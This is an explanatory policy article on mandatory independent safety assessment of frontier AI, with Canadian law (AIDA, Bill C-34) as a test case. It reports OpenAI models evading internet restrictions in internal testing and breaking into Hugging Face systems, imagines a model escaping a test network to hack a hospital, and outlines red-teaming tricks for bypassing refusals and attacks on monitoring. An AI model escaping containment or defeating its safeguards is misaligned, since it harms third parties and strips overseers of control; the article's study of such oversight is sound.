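# Mandatory independent safety assessment of frontier AI: the arguments for and against, with Canada as a test case

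## What an independent safety assessment is

An independent safety assessment is a structured judgment of whether an AI model and its safeguards could cause severe harm. People outside the company that built the model make this judgment, using tests and documents. The debate over making such assessments compulsory concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when they are built. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the far more numerous firms that build products on it or use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff for the frontier at one year behind the best existing systems, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing.

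Some places define severe harm in law. The AI safety law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 uses the term "catastrophic risk", which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring tools and invented legal citations fall well outside this definition, though other laws may apply to them.

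### From plan to release

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Post-training refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good outputs, and staff alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Engineers also connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools for browsing the web or running programs. An agent is a model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many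 steps with little supervision.

The developer can now deploy the model in two ways. Internal deployment is use inside the company, before or without public release, often to write code and do AI research. Release makes the model available outside the company. Some developers release a model as a service and keep the weights on their own machines, where they can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

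A check could take place at almost any point along this path. Before training, assessors can examine only the developer's plan, because there is no model to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that developers submit this plan for outside assessors to criticise, with evidence about the capabilities and risks they expect, their information security and the tests they intend to run. A law that applies this early must identify the relevant models before anyone can measure what they can do. Such laws usually use a compute threshold: the number of training operations above which the law applies. Illinois, California and New York all set theirs at 10²⁶ operations.

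An assessment could take place after a model is trained but before the developer's own staff start to rely on it. Recent events have made this timing more important. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An assessment timed for release would come too late to prevent an accident of that kind.

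The most familiar check is the one before release, and for an open-weight model it is the last that can keep a dangerous model out of circulation. When a model is offered as a service, assessment is also useful after release, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### The parts of an assessment

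Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a new model would help a novice, someone with no hacking experience, to carry out a cyberattack.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In some tests, the model works alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A high score there shows skill, but not how much of that skill a novice could use. Researchers measure that with an uplift trial, and the clearest published design comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly divided novices into a group with access to AI models and a group with only the internet, then gave both groups five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. A cyber version would ask two such groups to break into a practice network and count how many people in each succeeded.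 The internet-only group is essential because a model that merely repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

Results from such trials vary greatly with the model and the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of how much models help people with biological and chemical weapons. A 2024 OpenAI trial of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild effect, which was not statistically significant. A 2026 study of 57 novices, working at computers rather than in a laboratory, found that newer models made them about four times as accurate. Neither result is strong evidence about the next model, or about hacking.

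The assessor then tries to defeat the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. If the model refuses to help with a break-in, the assessor rewords the request or splits it into small steps that each look like routine maintenance. Both tricks still work some of the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers sometimes give outside testers a version of the model with its refusals removed, which shows how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed.

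The assessor examines who could steal the model's weights and how hard it would be, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for this, on which the higher levels mean protection against organised criminals and eventually against states. The assessor also looks at the company's internal procedures. For internal agents, Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors check whether the monitoring software covers the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether flags are properly reviewed. In the cyberattack example, the assessor would ask whether anyone at the company would notice a customer using the model to probe a hospital's network, and what they would do next.

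All of this can be used in a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants have to produce them. A safety case for the example might argue that the model gives novices little help beyond what they could find online, or that it gives real help but its refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, its weights are well guarded, and the company would catch persistent abusers. The format lets a reviewer see which claim the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

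How much a safety case proves depends partly on when the developer starts writing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release. Aerospace engineers test what a bird strike does to a propeller, but that test is one step in an argument that covers all of design and manufacture. A safety case written only at the end can show that the model did nothing terrible under test, but it provides much less evidence about whether the developer built the model with care.

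### Testing, auditing and approving

People often use "testing", "auditing" and "approval" interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about what governments have promised.

Testing examines a model, while auditing examines the company that developed it. Most outside testing so far has worked through an API, a software connection that lets testers send the model prompts and read its replies but see nothing else of the company. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. They argue that testing a model in isolation can lead to "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. For example, a model might refuse every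 harmful request in testing while the company protects its weights poorly.

Two recent exercises show what looking inside a company involves. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved. Both exercises were voluntary, narrow and well short of a full audit, but an outside tester with only API access could not have done either.

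Approval is a decision by someone with the power to refuse. A model can undergo thorough testing, and its developer a thorough audit, without anyone outside the company having the right to stop a release. The Illinois law provides for an audit but not for approval. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman wrote that the text does not on its face let the state say which models are "good or bad".

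An independent assessor is any person or body outside the developer, public or private, that carries out a safety assessment or checks one. The developer's own safety team sees the model first and knows it best, but it is not independent because it answers to managers who want to release a product. Private evaluators such as METR, Redwood Research and SecureBio usually get access to models by agreement with the developer, which can therefore influence what they examine and publish.

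Governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks, usually without regulatory powers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes found safety problems in tests before release, and developers then fixed them. This is good evidence that outside testing can find problems a company's own staff have missed, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer is unwilling to fix them. Canada also has an institute. In *Australia and Canada agree strengthen cooperation AI safety*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names the two countries' institutes as the channel for their joint work. Unlike all of these bodies, regulators have legal authority, though they may run no tests themselves and rely on what other assessors find.

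### Four levels of legal duty

Developers can promise to be careful without any law requiring it, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These promises leave developers discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which provides for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for it "when available and feasible". A statute can replace such wording with a legal duty, which can be light or demanding.

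The lightest requirement is to publish a safety policy. California and New York require this of large developers, and Illinois will from January 2028. In Illinois, the policy must state the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, what the developer will do when a model crosses one, and how it protects unreleased weights. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, also lists risks from internal use among the required subjects. Because the developer chooses the thresholds, the requirement guarantees that a policy exists but does little to ensure that it is good.

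A heavier duty requires developers to assess their own models and report what they find. In Illinois, a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, but it can say that none did. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally work this way.

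Most of the argument is about legal mandates, which are statutory duties to obtain an independent assessment, backed by penalties. Illinois has gone further in this direction than any other American state. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the state. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

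But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own published policy. This doesn't establish whether a particular model could hurt people, and a developer could comply faithfully with a weak policy. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators to test the models themselves. Both arrangements are called independent assessment, but a country that copied one would not get the benefits of the other.

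The heaviest duty is to obtain a public authority's approval before proceeding. Belfield describes two points at which a regulator could require approval. One is before a large training run, as regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The other is before release, based on independent tests. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Under a legal mandate that only requires an assessment, a developer can release the model even if the report is inconclusive, whereas under an approval regime it has to wait.

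Canada is a useful test case because its government has publicly endorsed independent assessment, but no known Canadian statute requires it. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the September statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". In November, Canada joined the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The declaration commits to safety standards overseen by national authorities. Most of the developers that a Canadian law would need to reach are based abroad, many of them in the United States. BNN Bloomberg reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that the US president rejected global control of AI at the United Nations in the same week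 as the September statement.

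## What Canadian law requires of frontier AI developers

No known Canadian statute in force in December 2026 requires frontier developers even to assess their own models for safety. Canada also has no general AI law. *Finding the balance* (2026), a survey by the law firm Osler, describes older laws that each deal with some of the harm AI can do.

The federal statute that most clearly applies to developers is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how companies collect, use and disclose personal information in commercial activity, whether a person or an AI system does the processing. A developer that trains a model on Canadians' photographs or stores their conversations with a chatbot must take the act into account. But PIPEDA covers only personal information, so it would not apply to a model trained only on chemistry papers, even if that model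 could give expert help with a nerve agent.

Provinces also regulate particular uses of AI. Quebec's Law 25 gives people the right to have a human review decisions an organisation makes about them entirely by automated processing. Since January 2026, Ontario employers have had to disclose when they use AI to screen job applicants. Both laws apply to the organisation that uses the AI, so a company has no duty under either merely because it built the underlying model.

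Product liability law applies more directly to developers, because a court can order a company to compensate people its product has injured. That gives developers a reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the injury and depends on someone tracing the injury to the model.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government tried to pass a general law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). It introduced AIDA in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which consisted mostly of privacy reforms. The act's main duties would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems, a term the original text left for later regulations to define.

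The company responsible for a system would have decided for itself whether the system was high-impact, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Canada's proposed AI law*. If it was, the company would have had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output. It would also have had to monitor its safeguards, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. According to the law firm BLG (2022), the company would have had to notify the minister if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to.

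None of this routinely involved anyone outside the company. An audit would take place only if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company might be breaking the rules. The minister could then order the company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, according to a summary that an MP quoted in a debate reproduced by openparliament.ca. The auditor would investigate the possible breach. An honest developer with good records might therefore never have been audited, even if its model was dangerous. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to hire an auditor every year.

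The minister could delegate these powers to a new AI and Data Commissioner. In *Federal Government Proposes New Law*, the law firm Blakes contrasted this post with that of the Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament. The AI commissioner would have worked inside the industry ministry, which also promotes Canadian AI companies. The powers included ordering a company to carry out the measures in an audit report and, in some circumstances, to stop using a high-impact system or making it available.

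The government introduced Bill C-27 five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original text had no category for models that can do many different tasks. The bill went to the House of Commons industry committee in April 2023. On 28 November, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the committee the text of the government's amendments (Fasken, *Bill C-27*, 2023). The letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) listed "obligations for general-purpose systems" among the five areas the amendments covered.

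The amendments also changed what counted as high-impact. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a marked-up copy of the bill, shows that a system would qualify if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule. The government's proposed classes included hiring, health care and policing. This test suits a tool built for one job but fits a frontier model poorly, because the most worrying uses of such a model are ones its developer never intended. The separate obligations for general-purpose systems mattered for this reason.

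Those obligations were the closest Canada has come to requiring a safety assessment of frontier models before release. In an exchange reproduced by openparliament.ca, a committee member said that developers would have had to assess the adverse effects of a general-purpose or high-impact system, and test whether the measures against harm and biased results worked, before it went on the market. The member mentioned no outside assessor. The amended bill would have required self-assessment, the second step on the scale of legal duties from publishing a policy to obtaining approval, with an audit as a backup.

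The bill also did little to address the scale of harm. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. A biological attack would have qualified because it injures individuals, but the definition did not distinguish between one injured person and ten thousand.

The committee never finished its work on the bill. Parliament's prorogation in January 2025 ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including AIDA (KYE Protocol, *AIDA*). The government has not reintroduced the bill.

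### The voluntary code and the directive for federal departments

In September 2023, while Bill C-27 was before the committee, the industry ministry published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems, meant to serve until AIDA became law. Companies that sign it agree to assess the foreseeable harms of their systems and to attack their own models to find weaknesses. Developers of systems that the public can use also agree to obtain third-party audits before release.

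The code went further on independent audits than AIDA, which would have provided for one only if a breach was suspected. But signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs and then skips the audit faces no penalty. Early signatories included BlackBerry, Telus and Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. The code was a stopgap, and with AIDA gone, no law is set to replace it.

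The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making is compulsory only for the government's own departments. Since 2019, it has applied to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, for example on a benefit claim or a visa application. The department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on how much its decisions could affect people. At the higher levels, the department must also obtain a peer review and keep humans involved in the decisions.

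This gives Canada some experience assessing AI before use and calling in outside experts when the stakes are high. But the assessment covers only the decision system, not the model underneath it. If a department built a visa tool on a foreign frontier model, its officials would have to consider whether the tool treated applicants fairly. They would have no reason to find out whether the same model could design malware, and no authority to make its developer tell them.

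### The AI Safety Institute and the 2026 strategy

The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with a budget of $50 million over five years. Its job is to advance the science of AI safety and work with similar institutes abroad. Part of the research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds independent scientists, and part through the government's National Research Council.

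The institute is not a regulator. The government set it up without a statute, so the institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. It can test models that anyone can use or download, and it can test others if their developers agree. Its budget averages only $10 million a year, a small fraction of what a developer spends on building one leading system.

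In *AI for All*, the national strategy that Prime Minister Carney presented on 4 June 2026, the government promised to expand the institute's capacity "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming* (Schmitz, 2026) sets out the strategy's main commitments. The government says in the strategy that trustworthy AI needs "a safety-first approach grounded in law", and the laws it promises are about consumer privacy and online safety. More evaluations would be useful, but without new legal powers the institute would still need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

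The strategy also includes a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme, meant to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products. The government will also renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme, so that testing and certification can follow recognised standards. The label may influence buyers, and it could influence sellers too if the government required it for its own contracts. But it applies to products, and a developer without a certificate could still train models and sell access to them unless a later law said otherwise.

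The certification programme could matter mainly by helping to produce the assessors and standards that a legal mandate would need. The strategy sets out to develop a "robust AI quality assurance ecosystem", but it is unclear whether that would produce assessors capable of examining a frontier model. Checking a commercial product against a standard takes different skills from finding out whether a new model can evade its developer's controls.

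### Bill C-34 and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, by the blogger arcanistzed, reports that federal officials met OpenAI after the shooting and that the company later told the government it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to law enforcement.

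Four months after the shooting, on 10 June, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, sponsored by Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). Most of the bill is about social media. It would ban accounts for children under 16, though a service could win an exemption. The bill would also create duties for companies that run AI chatbots, and Osler expects it to be among the first Canadian statutes to impose direct safety duties on them (*Bill C-34 at a glance*, 2026).

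The duties fall on the operator of a "chatbot service". The definition, reproduced in Barry Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026), covers an AI system that the public in Canada can reach through a website or app, that gives adaptive, human-like responses in conversation, and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably all qualify. The duties would apply only to services that the cabinet designates or whose number of users exceeds a threshold still to be set by regulation.

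An operator would have to take "adequate" measures against two kinds of risk. One is that the chatbot communicates harmful content, which the bill divides into seven categories, such as material that incites violence or induces a child to self-harm. The other is that the chatbot behaves harmfully, by posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into emotional attachment, or encouraging suicide or serious violence.

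If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person, the service must also immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The law firm DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), calls this requirement "almost certainly a direct response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting".

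The bill is a curious response to the complaint that OpenAI had not warned the police, because as introduced it would not require a company to have a policy on police referrals. Operators would have to publish a digital safety plan, and Osler's summary of the required contents includes the operator's criteria for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, "if any". A company with no such criteria could report that it had none. Osler had warned in March that broad reporting duties could lead companies to watch their users more closely.

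#### The Digital Safety Commission

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, with three to five full-time members appointed by the cabinet. The commission would assess safety plans and audit companies for compliance. It could summon witnesses, demand records, enter premises with a warrant and issue orders that the Federal Court can enforce.

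Its penalties would be far heavier than those Illinois has set for a missed audit. The Commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of an operator's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. A court could impose fines of up to $20 million or 5% for the most serious offences. The cabinet could also make regulations charging operators for the cost of the Commission's work.

The part of the bill that most resembles independent assessment would let the Commission accredit outside researchers and order companies to give them data. These data are limited to what a company lists in the inventory attached to its safety plan. If the inventory included the relevant records, researchers could study how often a chatbot gave dangerous replies to people in distress. Osler's account of the scheme does not include access to an unreleased model or to a version without its refusals.

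#### Training and dangerous capabilities

None of the duties that Osler lists applies to training a model, using it internally or measuring its capabilities. The bill applies once a chatbot is available to the public in Canada. The operator must then include risk assessments in its safety plan, but it writes these itself, and they cover harmful content and harmful behaviour as the bill defines them.

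One category of harmful content, terrorism content, does relate to catastrophic risk. It includes material that offers or provides "training, skills or expertise" to someone so that they or another person can commit an act of terrorism. A chatbot's instructions to an extremist on growing a pathogen could meet this definition, and its operator would have to take adequate measures against that risk. A sensible operator might commission an uplift trial to measure it. But the bill does not require one, and arcanistzed points out that it gives no criteria for judging whether a chatbot's measures are adequate, although it gives them for social media.

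Other dangers are further outside the act's scope. None of the seven categories covers help with hacking for profit, and the listed harmful behaviours do not include a model evading its developer's control. A future cabinet might extend the act some way towards dangerous capabilities, since regulations could add to the list of behaviours and prescribe further measures. But the duties would still fall on the operator of a public chatbot, and a model that escaped from a test environment before anyone outside the company had used it would not be a chatbot service.

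Two AI safety advocates cautiously welcomed the bill in rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted the government to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

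Many of those details have not been decided yet. The law professor Michael Geist counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and the Commission. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), he criticised the government for planning to build the regulator before working out the rules. Debate at second reading, where MPs consider a bill in principle, began on 21 October. The bill then went to the Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026).

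MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which amendments pass. MediaPolicy.ca expected those on the age ban and the definition of hate speech to get the most attention. After committee, the bill still has to pass its remaining stages in the Commons and then the Senate, and regulations have to follow. DLA Piper thinks it may take years for all the provisions to come into force even if Parliament moves quickly.

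### What parliamentary committees have recommended

Senators have asked for much more than Bill C-34 contains. In a 2026 interim report, the Senate of Canada's social affairs committee called on the government to urgently adopt a comprehensive legal framework for AI. The committee said the framework should follow the precautionary principle and include a "rigorous, risk-based, pre-deployment testing and regulatory enforcement regime". It said an independent regulator, at arm's length from the government, should enforce the framework.

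This would correct two weaknesses of AIDA, which put the commissioner inside the ministry and lacked routine outside scrutiny. But the recommendation covers AI in general, and the senators did not specify which models should undergo testing, whether the regulator or a hired assessor should run the tests, or whether a bad result should block release. A government could satisfy the wording either with an approval regime or by requiring companies to test their own products and send in the results.

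The committee had held only six meetings when it finished this phase of its work in May, and it listed emergency planning for superintelligence among the subjects for later phases. Its final report is due by the end of December 2026. The senators said in the interim report that Bill C-34 largely aligned with their recommendations. The bill does align with their recommendation for a new regulator, but it contains no equivalent of the testing regime they recommended.

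The Senate of Canada's human rights committee studied AI over the same months. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* deals with lost jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination, and lists the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms among its concerns. Those problems arise mainly when employers and public services use AI. Independently testing whether a frontier model could help a weapons programme would do little to address them, so the two committees' calls for accountability do not amount to support for the same law.

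The House of Commons has split its work on AI among several committees. The industry committee dealt with AIDA, the heritage committee has Bill C-34, and others have studied how AI affects particular industries and groups. On 1 December, Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, reported cross-party interest in a standing committee on AI, which would be an obvious place to send any bill on frontier models.

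### What Canada signed in September and November

The government has gone further in its diplomacy than in its bills. In the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, Carney and other leaders asked companies for testing and independent evaluation, and for enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments for common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents and access to expertise for all regions. Although the call contains the word "mandatory", the leaders did not ask governments to pass a law requiring the testing.

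A company could therefore meet the first request by writing a rule for itself. Carney's signature is good evidence that he thinks frontier models should undergo independent evaluation, and his government would find it awkward to oppose a bill by arguing that evaluation is unnecessary. But the signature does not commit him to any particular way of bringing evaluation about.

The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes Germany, Australia and Singapore, but not the countries where most frontier developers are based. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

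The Paris declaration of 9 November has stronger language. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" at every stage of a model's life, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. Parliament has not created an authority that sets safety standards for frontier models, so developers in Canada do not yet have "established" standards to comply with. Because the declaration also covers "recognized" standards, Canada could fill this gap more quickly by adopting standards written by another country or an international body.

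Developers also signed, but they made a weaker promise about evaluation. They will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Existing practice leaves outside evaluation largely to the developers' discretion, so the promise adds little to what they already do. They committed more firmly to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control in an emergency, including during training and internal use.

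The published versions of the declaration differ. The one from the Prime Minister of Canada lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, so three of the countries missing in September signed in Paris. Both lists of companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Google or Meta. The Dutch text also includes "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, while the Canadian text omits it. Verification is the part of the declaration closest to independent assessment, but the omission may only reflect an earlier draft, since the statement is still being updated, according to the Canadian page.

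Neither document is a treaty, and the Dutch government calls the declaration a "diplomatic statement". No Canadian regulator could fine a company for ignoring either.

### One foreign model, from training to sale

In a hypothetical case, a California company trains a frontier model called Heron on computers in Texas. Its engineers use Heron to write code for three months, and the company then sells it in Canada as a chatbot and as a service that other businesses can build on. A year later, the company publishes the weights of a smaller version. The table shows what Canadian law would require at each stage, assuming the law applies to companies based abroad.

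| Stage | Law in force, December 2026 | What Bill C-34 would add | Independent safety assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Privacy law, if the data include personal information | Nothing | No |
| Internal deployment | No duty specific to AI | Nothing | No |
| Release as a public chatbot | Privacy, consumer protection, human rights and product liability law | Measures against harmful content and behaviour, crisis intervention, a published safety plan | No, though the Commission could audit compliance |
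| Sale to a Canadian business | The same general laws, and Quebec's rules on automated decisions for the business | Chatbot duties for the business, if its product meets the definition | No |
| Use by a federal department | The directive on automated decisions, which binds the department | Nothing specific to departments | No, though higher-impact systems need a peer review |
| Publication of weights | No duty specific to AI | Nothing, unless someone runs a regulated chatbot with them | No |
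| Serious incident | Privacy law, if personal information leaks | Disclosure of any criteria for notifying police | No |

Suppose that during the three months of internal use, Heron escapes a test network and breaks into a Winnipeg hospital's computers. The hospital may have duties to its patients under privacy law, but no known Canadian AI law requires the California company to tell the federal government that its model was responsible. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could ask for an explanation, but the company could refuse. AIDA would have required a report to the minister when the use of a high-impact system caused material harm, but it is doubtful whether that duty would have covered a model still being tested abroad.

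Bill C-34 would have little or no effect on the company until it opened the chatbot to the Canadian public. By then it would have finished Heron's main training and chosen its safeguards. The Commission might learn from the safety plan that Heron handled suicidal users badly, and could order changes. If Heron were also unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids, the company would not have to mention this in the plan. Canadians might learn of it from the safety policy and the report that California requires, which Canadian officials can read but cannot enforce.

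Selling Heron to other businesses creates a different problem. A Toronto start-up that builds a companion app on Heron would be the app's operator, so the chatbot duties would fall on it. The start-up could change its instructions to the model and filter the replies. But as arcanistzed observes, a small operator probably cannot retrain the underlying model or harden it against attempts to bypass its safeguards. The California company could do both, but it would only be a supplier for this app.

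Once the weights are public, anyone in Canada can download the smaller Heron, remove its refusals and run it on their own machine. The definition of a chatbot service covers systems available to the public through a website or an app, but not a private copy on a laptop.

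## The case for a legal requirement

Early in 2026, the House of Commons ethics committee heard from several witnesses who think frontier AI could lead to catastrophe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, said that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at everything, and that nobody knows how to control it (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He wants governments to slow or pause AI development internationally. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, came closer to asking for a legal mandate, saying it was crucial that an independent agency or authority test AI systems for safety and reliability before they go to market.

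Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist under whom Krueger studied, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, he, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in the *Science* article "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and that governments should be ready to license the most capable models.

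Some young Canadians want a similar regulator for the chatbots they use. The Gen(Z)AI project picked 100 young people by lottery for four citizens' assemblies. They recommended an independent government body to enforce safety standards and carry out evaluations, audits and risk assessments, according to the excerpts in SFU News' *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms* (2026).

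Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada fears a catastrophe but does not put a new law first. He asked the same committee to make AI a cabinet priority and to lead talks on a global treaty. In the House of Commons of Canada's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2026), he said his group's white paper does not openly call for much new regulation, because AI changes so fast that a good rule may be out of date within a month. He compared today's AI to a bear cub that will be a full-grown grizzly by the time Parliament has legislated against scratches. His testimony supports several premises of the case for a mandate, but he does not argue for the mandate itself.

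### Who pays for a disaster

A developer collects the revenue from its model, but its losses are limited to what it owns. A disaster could cost far more than that, and most of the victims might never have dealt with the company. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore take some risks that are bad for society.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of spending another year on safeguards. The early release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. But the company can pay at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and releasing early is profitable. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

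These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real odds. Aguirre told the committee that many of the people building these systems put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. That is opinion, but those people have reasons to play the risk down. The argument holds even if the odds are far smaller. It assumes, however, that the developer keeps most of the benefit of an early release. If the model would also speed up medical research that the company cannot charge for, society gains more from the release than the company does, and the calculation would have to include that extra gain.

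Liability law closes part of the gap. Tessari L'Allié thinks developers should be responsible for how their models behave even after deployment, because they understand the models best. Liability works for injuries a company can afford to pay for, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave no court to sue in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulation as well as liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Canada already combines the two for nuclear power, where operators need a licence and are liable for up to $1 billion in damage without proof of fault.

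Disclosure would do little about this problem. The company in the example could publish the 1-in-1,000 figure and still make money by releasing early. The argument supports giving someone the power to stop the release, or requiring the developer to carry enough insurance to make early release unprofitable. An insurer would probably want an independent assessment before setting the premium.

### Judging one's own product

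An AI company's employees decide whether its model is safe enough to release, and the company earns money if they say yes. The evidence is often unclear, and even honest people tend to read unclear evidence in the way that suits them, so the company's own judgment is not enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. All of them are part of Anthropic's own governance. Williams and Freund, who research AI governance at GovAI, conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company "will effectively be grading its own homework".

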